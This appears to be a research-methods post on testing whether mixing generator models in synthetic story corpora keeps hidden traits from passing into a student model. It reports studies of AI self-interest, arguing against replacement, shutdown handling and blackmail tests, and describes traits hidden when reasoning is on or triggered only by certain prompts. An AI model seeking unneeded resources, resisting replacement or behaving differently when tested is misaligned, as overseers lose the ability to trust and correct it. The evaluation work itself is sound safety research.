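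This approach deliberately has every generator follow the same judgement about what the AI should do, so a mistake in the specification or brief reaches the whole corpus instead of being diluted by the mix. Detailed briefs can also make the prose more alike, as when Tice and colleagues' generators repeated a phrase from their shared prompt. The brief should therefore explain the reason for the AI's conduct in plain notes and ask each generator to express it through the story.

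The judge can reject drafts that still go wrong. If a story has only a small fault, the judge can point it out and the original generator can correct it, which keeps other models' wording out of the text. If all the generators keep failing the same brief, the brief is probably unclear, and a person should rewrite it before requesting more drafts.

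## How to tell whether mixing worked

A corpus can look varied and still produce a student that sounds like one of the models that wrote the stories, or that behaves well only in some contexts. To tell whether mixing worked, a developer has to train several students on different corpora and compare their behavior.

### Ten versions of the student

Suppose a developer has four generators. Generator A is an assistant built on the student's own base model, and B, C and D come from unrelated families. A full experiment has ten arms, which are versions of the student that differ only in their training stories.

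| Number of arms | Who writes the stories |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C or D alone |
| 1 | All four, a quarter each |
| 4 | Three of the four, a third each |
| 1 | Nobody (the control) |

Every generator writes one story from each brief, to the same length. For the mixed arms, the developer picks one of the existing stories for each brief, so these arms need no new stories. With 8,000 briefs and 2,500 tokens a story, each arm gets 20 million tokens, between the sizes of Anthropic's two story sets. The control trains on the same amount of ordinary text, and all ten students get identical post-training.

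The single-generator arms show what to expect from the mixture. Suppose the students trained on A, B, C and D alone apologize needlessly in 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of their answers. If habits average, the mixed student will do so in 25%. Leaving out A should then lower the rate to 10%, and leaving out B should raise it to 30%. If the mixed student's rate is 50% instead, A's habit is stronger than its share of the stories suggests.

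The developer should also compare the mixture with the best single generator, because using that generator alone would be simpler. This comparison should use new test questions, since the arm that scored best on the original ones probably did so partly by luck.

### Separating relatedness from the number of authors

Comparing the student trained on A's stories with those trained on B's, C's and D's shows the effect of using a related generator. Comparing the students trained on B, C and D separately with the student trained on all three shows the effect of using more generators, because none of these three is related to the student. Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment could not separate the two effects, because its single generator always came from the students' family.

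A's student may also differ for reasons unrelated to hidden traits. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) found that students learned better from generators in their own family, and suggested that shared tokenization and similar architecture explain this. A higher general-ability score in A's arm is therefore not evidence of an imprint.

The developer should also check that the student can pick up model-specific signals. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed subliminal learning in some models but found none in Ministral, a small model from the French company Mistral. One check is to give A a hidden preference for owls, have it write from briefs that don't involve animals, and remove any story that mentions birds. If a student trained on the remaining stories shows no new preference for owls, a clean result in A's arm is little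 evidence about whether A would be safe for another student.

### What to measure

The most informative traits are those on which the generators differ. Obeying a shutdown order that the AI can't verify is a good candidate, because Claude and Gemini handled such orders so differently. Others include arguing against replacement, refusing without an explanation and claiming to have feelings. The pilot stories will suggest more.

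The tests should also cover related traits. Zhao and Zhong's generator loved vermilion, but its student mostly learned to like red. Nief and colleagues found that students meant to love wolves often named the wolverine, and students meant to love dragonflies often chose bees. A search for the word "wolf" would miss the wolverine answers.

To measure agreement with the specification, the developer needs new situations, preferably written by people or by a model that wrote none of the briefs. To measure general ability, the developer needs a few standard tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions. Tice and colleagues found that their students did slightly worse on such tests, but could not afford the repeated training runs that would show how much of the drop was due to chance.

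Another model will probably have to classify the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour and found that the classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the noise. Most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models' answers, so asking more questions would help more than finding a better classifier.

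Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out if they affect both models equally. The biases are less likely to cancel out here, because the students may write in different styles and judges tend to favour styles like their own. It is safer to have the judge record what the student did (for example, whether it obeyed, refused or asked for proof) than rate the answer's quality.

### How an average can hide an imprint

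If one trait out of ten rises by 20 points and the others don't change, the average rises by only 2 points. If traits move in opposite directions, the average may not change at all.

Kaplan ran into this problem when fine-tuning a Qwen model on subtly harmful medical advice. In a preliminary test of seven traits, the overall score did not change, but the score for self-interest got about 18 points worse, meaning that the model more often sought resources or freedom that its task didn't require.

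Reporting every trait separately makes false alarms likely. With 20 independent traits and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. To address this, Kaplan wrote new questions for the two traits that had moved most and used only those questions for the main results. The change in self-interest shrank to 12 points but was still clear. A developer can do the same, using one set of questions to find traits that seem to have changed and another to confirm the changes.

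### Testing under varied prompts

A student that apologizes needlessly in 25% of its test answers may do so at about the same rate on all prompts, or in 70% of answers to prompts that resemble A's writing and 10% of answers to other prompts. Both patterns produce the same 25% score if the test contains equal numbers of prompts in each author's style.

To tell them apart, the developer can have each generator rewrite the test questions in its own style and compare the student's answers across the versions. The control should answer these versions too, because some wordings might lead any model to apologize more. Other versions should change the AI's name, the setting, the answer format and whether the AI has tools.

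The system prompt alone can determine whether a trait appears. Nief and colleagues repeated their wolf experiment with a training system prompt that called the Qwen student ChatGPT. The student then named the wolf in 98% of answers with that prompt, 13% with no system prompt and 1% with Qwen's usual one.

Reasoning before answering can also hide a change. Kaplan varied the share of harmful medical advice in the training data and tested the same Qwen students with reasoning on and off. The table shows how many points worse the students scored on self-interest than a student trained only on correct advice.

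| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

A student trained on 75% harmful advice looked normal with reasoning on. If a student can reason before answering, the developer should test it with reasoning on and with reasoning off.

Automated searches can find cues that nobody thought of. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool called SURF that writes prompts from random combinations of features, such as a topic or a way of phrasing a question. It scores the answers for a chosen fault, then writes more prompts with the features that produced the worst answers. In one example of misplaced behaviour, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked "Is 5+8=13?" and replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. A companion tool, TURF,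 traces such behaviour to patterns in the training data. A similar search might reveal that a student trained on a story corpus becomes secretive whenever a prompt mentions the sea.

### How many answers

Suppose one student shows a trait in 40% of answers and another in 30%. The number of independent answers needed from each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 40% and 30%, the result is about 350 answers per student. Distinguishing 40% from 35% would take nearly 1,500.

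Answers to the same question tend to be alike, so asking 35 questions ten times each gives less information than 350 independent answers would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this. Clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as uncorrected ones, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations. If they were three times as large, the 350 answers would provide about as much information as 39 independent ones.

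The developer should therefore use 350 different questions and ask every student the same ones. Comparing two students question by question is more precise, because some of the variation between questions cancels out.

A developer who finds no difference should report how large a difference the test could have missed. Kaplan's test, which used 30 questions in six wordings each, could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points in self-interest for a Qwen model that nearly always gave the aligned answer. For a Llama model whose answers varied more, the smallest shift it could detect was 8 to 11 points.

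### How many training runs

Even 10,000 answers from one student show only that student's trait rate. If the developer repeated the training with the same stories in a different order, the rate might change by several points. Comparing ways of making a corpus therefore requires several training runs for each one.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers trained a model three times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. The results varied more between these runs than between any of the data or training methods they compared. They estimate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per arm, and confirming a 3.2-point effect about 40. These figures imply that results typically varied by about 5 points from run to run.

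If σ is the typical variation between runs, and each of s runs answers n questions, the variance of an arm's average trait rate p is

(σ² + p(1 − p)/n) / s

Adding runs reduces both terms, while adding questions reduces only the second. The table assumes σ is 5 points, each student answers 350 independent questions, and the trait rate is between 30% and 40%.

| Difference to detect | Runs per arm | Runs for ten arms |
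|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 | 30 |
| 10 points | 6 | 60 |
| 5 points | 21 | 210 |

Asking ten times as many questions would only reduce the number of runs needed from six to about five. The value of σ matters much more and differs between traits and models. In Kaplan's study, students trained with different seeds gave similar results. The developer should first train the mixed arm several times, measure how much the results vary, and then decide how many runs the other arms need.

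Each repeat of the experiment should use newly written stories. Nief and colleagues found that the strength of subliminal learning depended mostly on the seed used to generate the data, and much less on the training seed. Reusing one set of stories would make the results look more certain than they are.

With six repeats, the four generators would write 480 million tokens, which would cost about $12,000 at the illustrative price of $25 per million. Training a student the size of Tice and colleagues' on the stories would cost a few dollars a run. Post-training it on as much data as they used would add roughly $250 a run, or $15,000 for all 60 runs. To save money, the developer could drop the arms that leave out B, C or D, but should keep the arm without A because it separates the effect of relatedness from the effect of the number of authors.

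### A warning from OpenAI

Tests that resemble the training stories can mislead. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI published a comparison of documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. It used Tice and colleagues' six-generator corpus and a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 good documents, another on 230,000 bad ones (about 340 million tokens each), and a third on none. All three then learned to reason by training on maths, coding and question-answering tasks, without any safety training.

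The three models ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions, but the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. They were even smaller on the textbook questions, which were less like the training data.

The pattern did not hold in more realistic tests. On five of seven chat tests, the models trained on good and bad documents scored about the same. The model trained on good documents did better on a blackmail test, but the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On all seven tests, both scored at least as well as the model trained without these documents. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI alignment may have mattered more than whether the AIs in the documents behaved well. In tests of the models as agents, the average scores did not differ significantly.

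A developer should therefore test a student on chat and agent tasks that look nothing like its stories. But the study doesn't rule out that stories can improve an agent's behaviour, because most types of document in the dataset were non-fiction, such as mock papers and news articles, and each condition had only one training run. Kutasov and colleagues' stories reduced misbehaviour in tests of agents, though their students also had chat training and the stories followed a detailed constitution.

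The study also doesn't test mixing. Both sets of documents came from the same six generators, and no model was trained on one generator's documents alone, so the results can't show whether using six generators helped, hurt or made no difference.

The control is essential because it shows whether the stories had any measurable effect. If every student trained on stories behaves like the control in agent tests, the stories had no measurable effect there, so those tests can't show whether the choice of generator matters.

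### Signs of failure

**One author's phrases dominate.** The developer can train a classifier on the four generators' stories and use it to label new stories that the mixed student writes. If it attributes 60% to A and 20%, 10% and 10% to the others, the effective number of generators in the student's writing is only 2.4. The control should write stories too, because a student built on A's base model may sound like A without any training on stories.

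If the control doesn't sound like A, the developer should check whether A's stories are longer, whether the judges rejected more drafts from the other generators, and whether A edited the final text. If none of these explains the result, replacing some of A's stories with versions that other generators wrote from the same briefs should help.

If every student trained on stories apologizes too much and the control doesn't, the cause is probably the briefs or a habit that all the generators share. The developer should improve the briefs and test them on a small batch before replacing the corpus. If the control also apologizes too much, the cause is probably the base model or post-training, and the developer should look there first.

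**The mixed student contradicts itself.** The developer can ask each student about the same situation 20 times and calculate how often two of its answers choose the same action. If they match 85% of the time for the single-generator students but only 50% for the mixed one, the generators probably taught different conduct, even if the mixed student's average score looks normal.

If the contradictions appear under every kind of prompt, the developer should find the stories about that situation, decide what the AI should do, and have the generators rewrite them from a clearer brief. If the student is consistent within each author's style but changes between styles, it has probably learned the authors separately. Every generator should then write from the same briefs for that situation, with the same action and reasons, so that the AI's behavior in the stories no longer depends on the style.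 The developer should retrain the student from its original base model, because further training on good examples may only hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good chat. The models could pass the standard tests but still gave harmful answers when a prompt resembled the code.
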